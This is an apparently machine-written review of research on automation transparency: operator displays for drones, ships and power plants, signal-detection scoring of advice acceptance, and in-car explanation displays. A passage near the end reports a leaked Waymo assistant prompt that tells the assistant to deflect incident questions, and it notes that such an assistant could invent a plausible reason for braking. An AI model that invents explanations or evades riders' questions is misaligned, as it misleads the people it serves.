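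As in the harbour problem, the operator needs the reasons for both plans in a form she can compare, because she can't judge whether plan B is better by knowing only why plan A is good. The display therefore showed why vehicles were chosen, for instance that one drone was the fastest and that a ground vehicle had technology for avoiding pedestrians.

An operator supervising several machines first has to work out which of them needs her attention. Chen and colleagues suggest a timeline with a row for each vehicle, showing how long each task will take and when the vehicle will be free. If a vehicle loses contact, they would mark where the link failed with a red X on the map and use dashed lines to show where the vehicle was going and where its instructions will now take it. Cha and colleagues describe a display for a swarm of drones that marks part of a route yellow if a drone has enough battery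 to get there but not to return, and red if it can't get there at all. Predictions are especially valuable in this job because they let the operator attend to a drone before it is in trouble. She can look up the reasons for its route after she selects it.

Monitoring a single machine sounds easier, but the person doing it often has another job. Boyce and colleagues imagined a soldier with a small screen mounted on his body armour, who has to keep the squad informed about the robot while moving through woods where an attack is possible. Their first design had three versions:

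- The basic version showed the state of the robot's sensors, fuel and other resources in green, yellow or red.
- Another added the hazards and advantages of the terrain, as icons on the map with red or green rings around them.
- The fullest version added the resources the robot expected to lose, with semi-opaque colours for anything uncertain.

The later design put the essentials in an "at a glance" panel in the corner of the screen, with icons for the robot's current action, its main motivator and the predicted result. Red blocks beside the result icon show how much of a resource, such as battery charge, the robot expects to use. One solid block and one semi-opaque block mean that it will certainly use a little and may use more. Cha and colleagues say the design differs from IMPACT because someone defending a base needs many functions and options, while a squad under threat needs an immediate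 answer. But the panel doesn't show the soldier how the robot weighed its goals.

Ships are harder to design for because the operator's job can change during a voyage. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes between remote supervision, where someone on shore watches and intervenes if necessary, and remote control, where that person steers. Some supervisors follow the incoming information and decide when to take over. Others stand by until the ship signals that it needs help, and they begin with almost no situation awareness.

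A supervisor on standby first needs a short briefing. The interface in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) is meant to show what the system has detected, what it is doing about it, and when the operator should take over. After each test, the researchers asked participants whether they had understood what the anomaly was, what the ship had done, and what they themselves should do next. These questions are sensible for any handover, including one in a car.

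A supervisor who is following the ship's manoeuvres can use more detail. To avoid a collision, a navigator has to assess the encounter, decide which of the international collision rules applies, and act. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that show which rule the system applied and the expected distance and time of the ships' closest approach. If the screen reads "Vessel crossing from starboard: give way", the navigator can check the system's assessment against the radar and its action against a rule she already knows. The harbour operator has no shared rulebook, so she has to judge the program's weights herself.

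In an experiment with 34 navigators, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues varied how much a collision-avoidance display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Separating input data from reasoning improves on SAT level 2, because a system can calculate correctly from wrong inputs, as the harbour program did. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display also showed its reasoning.

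### In the main display or beside it

Once designers know what to show, they have to decide where to put it. Cha and colleagues draw on display principles by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and others. One is that information people must combine for a single task should be close together, because moving attention between distant parts of a screen takes time and effort. The principle favours putting explanations in the main display, which for most operators is a map or chart. A ship's predicted path belongs on the chart because the navigator has to compare it with the coastline and the other ships.

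Chen and colleagues note that lines on a map work well for no-fly zones and impassable ground but less well for abstract constraints. A priority such as a 50% weight on speed has no location, so it is better shown in a panel beside the map.

IMPACT's designers got the balance wrong in their first version. They put the reasons for the two plans in pie charts at the side, one above the other, so participants had to compare the plans slice by slice. Participants also made little use of the map. The second version had a panel below the map with scales for time, coverage, fuel and capability. Each plan was a circle on each scale, placed higher the better the plan did. The most important scale was the widest and furthest left. The designers also added information to the map, including a marker on each vehicle showing how long it would take to arrive.

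### Always visible or on request

An operator doesn't have to search for information that is always visible, but it takes up space and attention even when she doesn't need it. Designers can instead put it behind a click. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on menus for this, because the information disappears when the operator leaves the menu, and she then has to remember it while she looks at something else.

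Information on request also has the weakness that an operator must suspect a problem before she asks. If the drone seems a reasonable choice to her, she won't open a panel called "Assumptions". A good compromise would always show the few assumptions that could reverse the decision and put the rest of the reasoning behind a click. For the squad robot, whose screen has little room, Cha and colleagues suggest showing the underlying logic on request.

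How much an operator needs to see can also change during a task. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends offering more of an agent's reasoning and predictions during planning or when uncertainty is high. In a familiar task, people can often infer what the agent will do from its visible actions. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains, and when, to avoid overloading her. Such a display might remove the explanation she needs when she is busiest. It would also conflict with another of Wickens's principles, consistency, which lets people find things without searching.

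### Pictures, numbers or text

Pictures are quick to read and good for comparisons. The operator can see which of two circles is higher without arithmetic, and a soldier can check a coloured icon at a glance. Numbers are more exact, but people misjudge them, especially near the ends of the scale. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rise from 95% to 99%, which looks small although the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend considering ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics for comparing uncertainties. Numbers are still useful when the operator has a limit to compare them with, such as the fuel needed to get home.

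Operators have to learn what icons mean, and different designs use the same visual features differently. In IMPACT, a larger vehicle icon means a faster vehicle, and a faded one means that something about the vehicle is uncertain. In another design that Chen and colleagues describe, a larger icon means an earlier arrival, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator switching between these systems could mistake a drone with the wrong equipment for one with an uncertain arrival time. Chen and colleagues also criticise a design that combined five kinds of evidence about trust in a single icon, because it had too many combinations to remember and some looked almost identical.

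Text is slower to read, but it can give a cause or an assumption that would be hard to draw. The second version of IMPACT marked an uncertain prediction with a hollow circle and explained it in yellow text at the same height on the screen. Bhaskara quotes one message, which said that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent "assumes that the man will be found quickly". The circle shows the operator where to look, and the text gives her an assumption she can check. In the harbour, the message could be as short as "Assumes clear air".

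## Do operators decide better when they are shown more?

The message "Assumes clear air" belongs on the harbour screen only if operators who see it make better decisions. Researchers have tested displays like this in dozens of experiments, often with a program that gives mostly good advice and some bad. People who see more of the program's reasoning tend to accept more of the good advice, but they seldom get better at rejecting the bad advice, even though catching it is the main reason to have an operator.

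### Scoring decisions

Researchers call it a hit when an operator accepts right advice and a correct rejection when she refuses wrong advice. The two possible errors are under-reliance, which is refusing right advice, and over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice.

Suppose that the harbour program makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. The operator works through them once with a basic display and once with a fuller one. (The numbers are invented.)

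| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 25) | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Criterion, c | −0.29 | −0.58 |

With the basic display, she makes 75 correct decisions, the same number she would make by accepting all the advice without looking. The total doesn't show how she is deciding, because it depends on both how well she can tell good advice from bad and how readily she accepts it.

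Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates the two. It assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how good it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and she accepts everything above some cut-off. If the impressions in each group form bell curves of equal width, her acceptance rates reveal how far apart the curves are and where her cut-off lies:

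- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct recommendations the operator accepts, and F is the share of incorrect ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With the basic display, H is 0.80 and F is 0.40, so z(H) is 0.842 and z(F) is −0.253. That makes d′ about 1.10 and c about −0.29. With the fuller display, H rises to 0.92 and z(H) to 1.405, while F stays the same.

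A d′ of 0 means she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and higher values mean she tells them apart better. A c of 0 means she makes the two kinds of error at the same rate, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting. The fuller display improved her judgement. If it had only made her readier to say yes, she would have had to accept 15 or 16 wrong recommendations, instead of 10, to reach 69 hits.

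Her c also became more negative, which researchers describe as a stronger bias towards agreeing. That bias can be appropriate when three quarters of the advice is right. If both errors are equally bad, the best c for someone with her sensitivity is ln(25/75) ÷ 1.66, or about −0.66, so she is still slightly too reluctant to agree. If approving a bad plan is three times as bad as refusing a good one, the best c is 0.

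A harbour authority worried about bad plans might therefore prefer a display that left her hits at 60 but cut the wrong recommendations she accepted from 10 to 5, even though she would make 80 correct decisions instead of 84. Its d′ would be almost the same, at 1.68. Displays rarely reduce wrong acceptances in this way in experiments.

### An adviser that is right three times in four

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a task very similar to the harbour task. They asked 131 students to choose between two crewless vehicles on each of 200 missions, considering travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the two and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the program had been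 right.

On half of the missions, the display showed little more than how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. On the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had calculated the scores. If the program left out a patch of rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. If it miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart showed the wrong number. A student could find these mistakes by comparing the chart with the map. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the missions where the advice was right, so that a mistake didn't always mean the recommendation was wrong.

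| | Less information | More information | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No reliable effect |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Criterion, c | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 | 0.05 |

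The effect sizes are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that the display accounts for. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The effect on sensitivity looks more modest when expressed as a difference in standard deviations, at between 0.3 and 0.4. For every 100 missions, students accepted about four more of the 75 right recommendations with the fuller display, and about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display.

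The students could see evidence of the program's mistakes but caught no more of those mistakes. They may have used the charts to decide faster rather than to check the program. The missing rain symbol is also easy to overlook, because a chart drawn from incomplete data still looks complete. The harbour program's precise arrival time had the same problem.

The fuller display gave students the adjusted scores, which they otherwise had to work out themselves. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from doing less arithmetic rather than from seeing how the program worked.

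Other experiments with similar missions also found that a fuller display improved accuracy. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They were less accurate with the shorter limit, and the fuller display only partly offset this. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) added a warning, shown whenever a student's trust seemed inappropriate, to take more time and check the display. The fuller display improved accuracy again, but the warning did not.

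### Do confidence ratings help?

About half of the 131 students also saw a confidence rating for each of the Recommender's recommendations. The rating was either "highly" confident, which the students had learned meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. These percentages matched how often the Recommender was right. Yet Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who saw the ratings did no better on any measure than students who didn't.

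The students paid attention to the confidence ratings. When the program was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its right advice, 87% compared with 91%. The ratings changed how readily students accepted advice but had no reliable effect on how well they told right advice from wrong (d′). At those rates, students decided correctly on about 88% of the missions where the program was highly confident. Accepting every recommendation on those missions would have raised that to 90%.

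The researchers had expected a low rating to prompt students to check the charts, so that ratings and charts would work better together than separately. They found no sign of this.

An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter had a better result. Pilots used a program that advised them about ice on the aircraft, and those who saw its changing confidence accepted less of its bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the program was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all such advice, as some said they did. That strategy would have led to worse decisions with the Recommender, because even its less confident advice was right more often than not.

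In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 students used a program's advice to steer a ship clear of collisions, and half of them saw a percentage rating beside each recommendation. Students who saw the ratings followed 75% of the advice on turns, compared with 72% for the others. When the advice was wrong, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. Neither difference was reliable, but the second gives no reason to think the ratings prevented over-reliance.

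These percentages were also much less informative than they could have been. Advice rated 65% to 69% was wrong 41% of the time, while advice rated 75% to 80% was never wrong. Students would have had to learn that a difference of ten percentage points on the screen meant such a large difference in reliability.

An explanation given before the task worked better. In an earlier experiment in the same work, 72 students learned in training that the program took account of the rule that a ship should normally pass behind the other. They followed 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which went against that rule, compared with 48% in a previous experiment without this explanation. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%. But the researchers had also changed the program to follow the rule more closely, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

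### When the adviser is nearly always right

The automation conundrum predicts that people will check a program less as it becomes more reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fuller display prevents this. Its 193 participants used a Recommender whose information was accurate on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw the program's final scores, and half also saw how it had calculated them. To score a hit, participants had to accept the right plan and also say correctly whether the program's information was accurate, so accepting the right plan by luck wasn't enough.

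When people saw only the final scores, those using the less reliable program had clearly fewer hits than those using the more reliable one. This difference disappeared when they could see the calculations. The fuller display helped people recognise good advice from a program they had reason to doubt. It also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

Seeing the calculations did not help people catch the more reliable program's mistakes. Among people who saw them, those with the less reliable program rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable one rejected only 65%. People who had the more reliable program and saw only its final scores did about as well, at 67%. The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is suggestive, because a direct comparison found it but a broader test did not find that the effect of showing the calculations depended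 on the program's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the calculations closely once they trusted the program. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they couldn't tell whether people failed to look or looked and failed to understand.

This may help to explain the better result from IMPACT, the coastal defence project. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw more of the program's reasoning and predictions accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones, without taking longer. The program's first choice was often the worse plan, so people had good reason to keep checking it. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), which covers experiments with 208 and 163 participants, also reports a trend for transparency to help most when a program is less reliable.

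The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an exception even to that pattern, from an experiment with programs that help people detect targets. When the program was accurate 33% or 66% of the time, people with the transparent version raised more false alarms than people with the opaque one, and they missed no fewer targets.

Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found a clearer case of harm in another experiment with crewless vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency in that experiment led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity. However, van de Merwe and colleagues cite what seems to be the same experiment as evidence that transparency made decisions more accurate. Both accounts could be right. In the harbour, an operator with the basic display would make more correct decisions simply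 by accepting more advice, because most of it is good. Her total would rise to about 79 even if her d′ stayed at 1.10, and could still rise if her d′ fell slightly.

More information can also do harm when people don't know how to use it. In the RoboLeader experiments, by Julia Wright and colleagues, a program suggested changes to a convoy's route, some of them wrong. When operators knew little else about the route, seeing the program's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. When the display also gave the age of each report, they became more complacent again. They had no way to tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still true. Bhaskara concludes from such studies that the highest level of transparency is not always the best.

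### Experiments with professionals

Students may miss errors that an experienced operator would recognise. Professionals are harder to recruit. Their tasks are also harder to score, because they supervise a process instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal after another.

The most realistic experiments used licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson first made individual automatic controllers more visible, partly by showing their activity next to the equipment they controlled. According to a summary by van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. Situation awareness improved only when the system also reported which equipment had failed and why.

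Another experiment used automation that could start up the whole plant, with separate screens showing its past and current activities. With these screens, the operators performed no better, detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's data less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. This supports putting explanations in the main display. But the experiment changed both the automation and the location of the information, so it can't show which change caused these results.

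The system's reasoning slowed down the 34 ship navigators. Tatasciore and colleagues count that study among several with professionals that broadly support transparency, but they also advise care where decisions are urgent. A few more seconds matter little to a navigator with ten minutes before the closest approach, but they could matter a great deal to the safety driver in the braking car.

In another study, airline pilots working from the ground diverted aircraft that could not land at their planned destination, using a program that proposed alternative airports. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the pilots checked the proposals less when the program gave them more information. Checking is unnecessary if the explanation already contains what the pilot needs to know, but skipping it is dangerous if the explanation only seems complete. The number of checks doesn't show which was the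 case.

### Letting operators choose what they see

People who ignore information that is always on the screen might read it more carefully after asking for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Students completed some missions with the basic display, some with the fuller one, and some with a choice between the two.

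In one experiment, 73 students asked for the fuller display on only 39% of the missions where they had a choice, although asking carried no penalty. Twelve never asked for it. The students chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but hardly more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. In a second experiment, 88 students chose it on 43% of missions, and 21 never did.

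Having the choice did not improve the students' sensitivity in either experiment, compared with always seeing the basic display or the fuller one. This gives little support for showing reasoning only when users click for it. The students seem to have asked for help when the problem looked hard, but a program can also be wrong about a problem that looks easy. The researchers could not tell whether asking more often would have helped, because the missions on which students asked were also the harder ones.

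The fuller display did less well than in the group's earlier work. In the first experiment, it raised hits but not sensitivity. The researchers suspect this was partly because they switched displays from one mission to the next, and partly because students could study each mission before the advice appeared. In the second, they gave each display its own block of 50 missions. The fuller display gave no advantage to students who used it in the first block, but a clear advantage of 0.6 standard deviations in sensitivity to those who used it in the last. People apparently need practice with the task before the extra information helps, so a short trial with new operators could underestimate a good display.

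The researchers then combined the results of six experiments on this task, including the disappointing ones. On average, the fuller display increased hits, sensitivity, speed and trust, and reduced workload. It also made operators more biased towards agreeing, and no better at rejecting wrong advice. This is good evidence that the pattern is real for this task, but all six experiments came from the researchers' own group and used much the same invented missions.

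### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the wider research reach conclusions that range from a large benefit to no demonstrated benefit. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found "an overall trend" in favour of transparency. The evidence was best for people who respond to proposals or supervise a system. The results were unclear for people who only monitor a system, partly because researchers rarely measured their performance.

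Their review also addresses the worry that more information overloads people. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload. In one, participants supervised a robot whose messages explained, for example, that it was turning because of an obstacle. Longer messages added that it was turning to avoid a collision, which participants could have guessed. Participants reported more workload with the longer messages, and their situation awareness didn't improve.

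Van de Merwe and colleagues could not average the results, because many experiments reported too few statistics, so they counted how many found a benefit, no effect or harm. Counting gives an experiment with ten participants much the same weight as one with 176. Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and some of those found an improvement. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found that better situation awareness goes with moderately better performance. Transparency could plausibly improve performance by improving situation awareness, but the two may also be linked because skilled operators are better at both.

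Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) did calculate averages. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which Wickens co-wrote, they found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, both in normal operation and when the automation failed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation.

Rajabiyazdi's doctoral research reached a much more sceptical conclusion. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) counts 81 studies in the review by Sargent and colleagues. Her own search found 46 experiments that met stricter rules, including random assignment to conditions, and 30 of them measured task performance. She then compared the effects of similar changes, such as adding one kind of information to a display and changing nothing else. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that ten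 comparable studies were not enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

That finding doesn't show that transparency is useless, because ten mostly small studies leave a margin of error wide enough that it could hide a real but modest benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. She also ran an experiment in which 24 engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a program's help. She found no evidence that displays of the program's rules and of the data that most influenced it improved the students' decisions, trust or workload.

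Much of the disagreement comes from what each review counts as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how a program works. The ship experiments suggest that instructions can help where ratings do not, so combining all three may give a reliable average that describes none of them well. Rajabiyazdi's stricter comparisons avoid some of this problem but leave few studies to combine.

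The way researchers score performance matters too. In most of these experiments, the program is right more often than wrong, so anything that makes people accept more advice will probably raise their total of correct decisions. Sargent and colleagues found this increase in dependence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the group behind the Recommender also found higher sensitivity. Still, a review that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether operators caught more of the program's mistakes.

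The participants and tasks limit how far all of these reviews apply to operators at work. Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people with no experience of the job, often students. The Recommender's students made one decision at a time, knew that the program could be wrong and found out at once whether it had been right. The program gave wrong advice on every fourth or fifth mission. An operator at work may get wrong advice once a month, find out much later that it was wrong and have other tasks in the meantime. Those conditions would probably make her worse at rejecting wrong advice. But she also knows things students don't, such as how fog affects a drone, and may notice an omission they would miss.

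*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI) in general, found that people did better with an AI system that explained its advice than with no help. The explanations added little to the gain from the advice itself, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger improvements, which suggests that weak studies make the benefits look larger.

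Even a reliable average would not be enough to predict how a company's own display will affect performance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that displays improve performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 23% of displays would make performance worse. Rajabiyazdi recommends calculating a prediction interval, which is the range where the next system's effect is likely to fall. A company that relies on operators to catch errors therefore has to give them time to practise with its display, then show them deliberately wrong advice and count how much of it they reject.

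## Do in-car displays help passengers?

Researchers who study passengers mostly ask them whether they trust the car, feel safe, understand what it is doing and find the display tiring. They can't test whether a display helps by counting how much wrong advice passengers reject, because passengers have no pedals and nothing to approve. Someone using a driver-assistance system may not be steering, but she has to take over when the system reaches its limits, so researchers can also measure how quickly and safely she does it.

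### What cars show today

Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems show simplified pictures of the road. Tesla's screen shows the lane markings and nearby vehicles that the software has detected, with a line for the planned path. The screens in Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis have shown riders a similar scene, along with short messages about what the car is waiting for. Passengers can compare the picture with the view from the window to check, for example, that the car has detected a cyclist beside them.

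Waymo has since redesigned its interface for the Ojai, a newer robotaxi. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* reports that the Jaguars won't get the new interface. Waymo's July announcement, *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), describes three screens that change depending on where riders sit. A lone rider in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show a simple view of the trip or a media player. A "Calm Mode" dims the screen and shows very little trip information. The announcement does not mention detected road users, the planned path or reasons for stops, so it is unclear whether the new screens show them.

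Calm Mode suits many passengers, though it would be a strange feature for a safety driver. Some passengers don't look at the screen at all. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home late from a party in Los Angeles when firefighters opened the door to ask if he was all right.

The Ojai also has Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which a rider starts with a button on the screen. According to Waymo, it can change the temperature, find a coffee shop, give information about the journey and answer general questions about the company's cars. It can also pass on a request to pull over, but otherwise it has no control over the car's movement or route, and it "does not have access to real-time driving data".

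So when a passenger asks Gemini why the car just braked, the program has no information about the braking. It could truthfully answer that Waymo's cars sometimes stop for hazards that riders can't see. Any reason it gave for this particular stop would be a guess, though the passenger might find it convincing.

An early draft of the assistant's instructions suggests that Waymo wanted to prevent such guesses. Wong, a researcher who looks for unreleased features in apps, found the draft in the code of Waymo's app in December 2025. The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* describes how the draft separates the assistant from the driving software. According to Dataconomy (2025), the draft told the assistant not to explain, confirm, deny or speculate about what the car was doing or about specific driving events, and to deflect questions about incidents without sounding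 defensive or apologetic. The draft supplied the rider's name and total number of trips, so the assistant would have had more data about the passenger than about the drive. Waymo may have changed these instructions before the release.

Declining to answer is better than inventing a reason, but riders do have questions about why a car acted as it did. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes.

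### "The car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

*Why did my car just do that?* (2015), by Koo, Kwac and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on spoken explanations in cars. The researchers put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, one group heard a "how" message, "The car is braking", and another heard a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead". A third group heard both messages, and a fourth heard neither.

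Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove poorly. Those who heard only the "why" message drove better, and drivers preferred that message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

It makes sense that hearing the reason helps a driver who may have to act. She can feel the car braking, so hearing about it adds little, but hearing "Obstacle ahead" lets her know where to look. Messages that gave both the action and the reason probably annoyed people because they had more to listen to at a busy moment. A driver might reasonably accept some annoyance in return for safer driving, but a passenger doesn't get that benefit, so the reason alone is probably better for him.

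### Detected objects and planned paths

Most later experiments have used pictures, often graphics drawn over the road on a simulated windscreen. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* and add their own study. The pictures' effects depend on what they show.

In 2021, Colley, Eder and colleagues found that a display improved situation awareness when it coloured each part of the scene according to how the software had classified it, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. Trust and mental load stayed about the same. They tested the display in a simulated drive with 32 people and a video of a real drive with 41.

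In a 2022 online study of 216 people by Colley, Rädler and colleagues, showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. A car has one planned path, but at a busy junction it may have a dozen predictions about other road users, and the viewer can see within seconds when one is wrong. Participants also liked the predictions least, and a poor opinion of the display was associated with a poor opinion of the car's abilities. A cluttered screen could therefore make people distrust a car that drives well.

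Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested in-car displays on real roads in *What and When to Explain?* (2023). Passengers saw graphics through a mixed-reality display, which adds computer images to the view of the real world. The graphics showed what the car had detected, which parts of the scene it was giving weight to, or both. They appeared either all the time or only when the traffic was risky.

Kim and colleagues found that showing passengers what the car had detected improved their trust, situation awareness and feeling of safety without adding mental load, even though the display didn't explain the car's actions. They also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which was most useful for passengers who felt overwhelmed.

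The rise in trust differs from what Colley, Eder and colleagues found. The setting may explain the difference, since a person moving through traffic needs more reassurance than one watching a video at home. Showing detected objects also gives passengers something like an explanation when the cause of the car's behaviour is obvious. If the car slows and the screen highlights a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the passenger can infer why it slowed.

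Where and how an explanation appears also matters. According to a summary by Colley and colleagues, one study found that windscreen graphics and light strips explaining the car's next movements improved the ride, while additional explanations in a phone app did not improve it further. In another, a symbol with a few words was enough to communicate a critical situation, such as animals crossing. A third found that a miniature world or a simulated character could increase trust, but people differed in how much they felt they needed one.

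### Does showing uncertainty help drivers take over?

It is useful for a driver who must take over from the car to know when it is close to its limits. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 59 Swedish drivers sat in a car that drove itself through snow. One group saw bars showing how well the car could cope with the conditions, and the other did not.

Drivers who saw the bars took control sooner when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. Lower trust was probably appropriate, since the car could not always handle the snow, and the faster takeovers suggest that the bars helped.

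Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simple human-like symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it had better situation awareness and, when the automation failed, reacted with more time left before a collision. Drivers in the experiment with the permanent bar also handled failures better, but they trusted the automation less, while those who saw the symbol trusted it more. One possible reason is that a permanent bar keeps reminding drivers of the car's limits, while drivers may take the absence of an occasional symbol to mean that the car is fine.

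Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues studied how to display uncertainty and whether displaying it helps drivers. In 2018 they asked 46 people to sort graphics by urgency and found that hue communicated urgency especially well. That experiment did not test whether the graphics improved driving. In a simulator experiment published in 2019, they showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted their trust and their glances to the level of uncertainty, and they took over control more safely. But the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task.

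Colley and colleagues note that these displays can also hide the source of the uncertainty. Marking the uncertainty on the object or lane concerned would show the driver where to look.

The case for showing passengers the car's uncertainty is much weaker. They would bear the extra mental load and perhaps worry more, but the most they could do is ask the car to pull over.

### When more information changes little

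A study of drivers' choices was less encouraging. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine themselves behind the wheel of a self-driving car. In one scenario, another car cuts in on a busy highway. In the other, the self-driving car suddenly slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street, and only later does a school come into view from behind some trees.

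Each participant had the same kind of display in both stories. The basic display resembled an ordinary satellite navigation screen. The fuller one showed all the information the car was processing and what it would do next. Both designs came from an earlier workshop in which people drew the displays they wanted.

Each story had three scenes, and after each scene participants chose what they would do, such as let the car continue, check their phone or take over. The researchers sorted the answers into three states (normal, alert and takeover) and calculated how often people moved from one to another. For example, 57 people were alert in the first highway scene and 25 of them took over in the second, so the chance of that move was 44%. A model built from such chances is called a Markov chain, and in its simplest form a person's next state depends only on the current one.

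The amount of information had no statistically significant effect on these moves on the highway (p = 0.33) or in the suburb (p = 0.59). These tests do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that transparency made a significant difference.

When the other car cut in, 33% of the alert people with the fuller display took over, compared with 52% of those with the basic one. Among people in the normal state, the difference was reversed, with 34% taking over with the fuller display and 20% with the basic one. The first difference could easily be chance, because only 57 people were divided between the two displays, but a good display might well calm people who are already watching and rouse those who aren't.

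The situation mattered far more. Of the people in the normal state, 27.5% took over when the other car cut in, but only 6.5% did so when their own car slowed for no visible reason, and 68% stayed as relaxed as before. Passengers may see an unexplained slowdown as harmless.

The participants looked at AI-generated still images and read a story, with no traffic to frighten them and no time pressure. They may act differently in a car than they said they would. The study is therefore weak evidence that information makes no difference to takeovers, and the simulator experiments deserve more weight because they measured actual driving.

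### Do the benefits last?

Nearly all of these experiments tested each person only once. A display that reassures people on a first ride could bore or irritate them by the third. The new experiment by Colley and colleagues followed 74 people in the United States who used a simulated car on their own computers over three days. It also tested whether a program could adjust the display to suit each person.

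The display had 16 settings, which controlled what appeared on the windscreen and how large or transparent each graphic was. The graphics could include detected objects, pedestrians' likely intentions, the car's planned path and other road users' predicted paths. In one version of the tuning, the program began with five random designs. The participant took a 33-second simulated drive with each and rated the design for trust, predictability, perceived safety, mental load, usefulness and looks.

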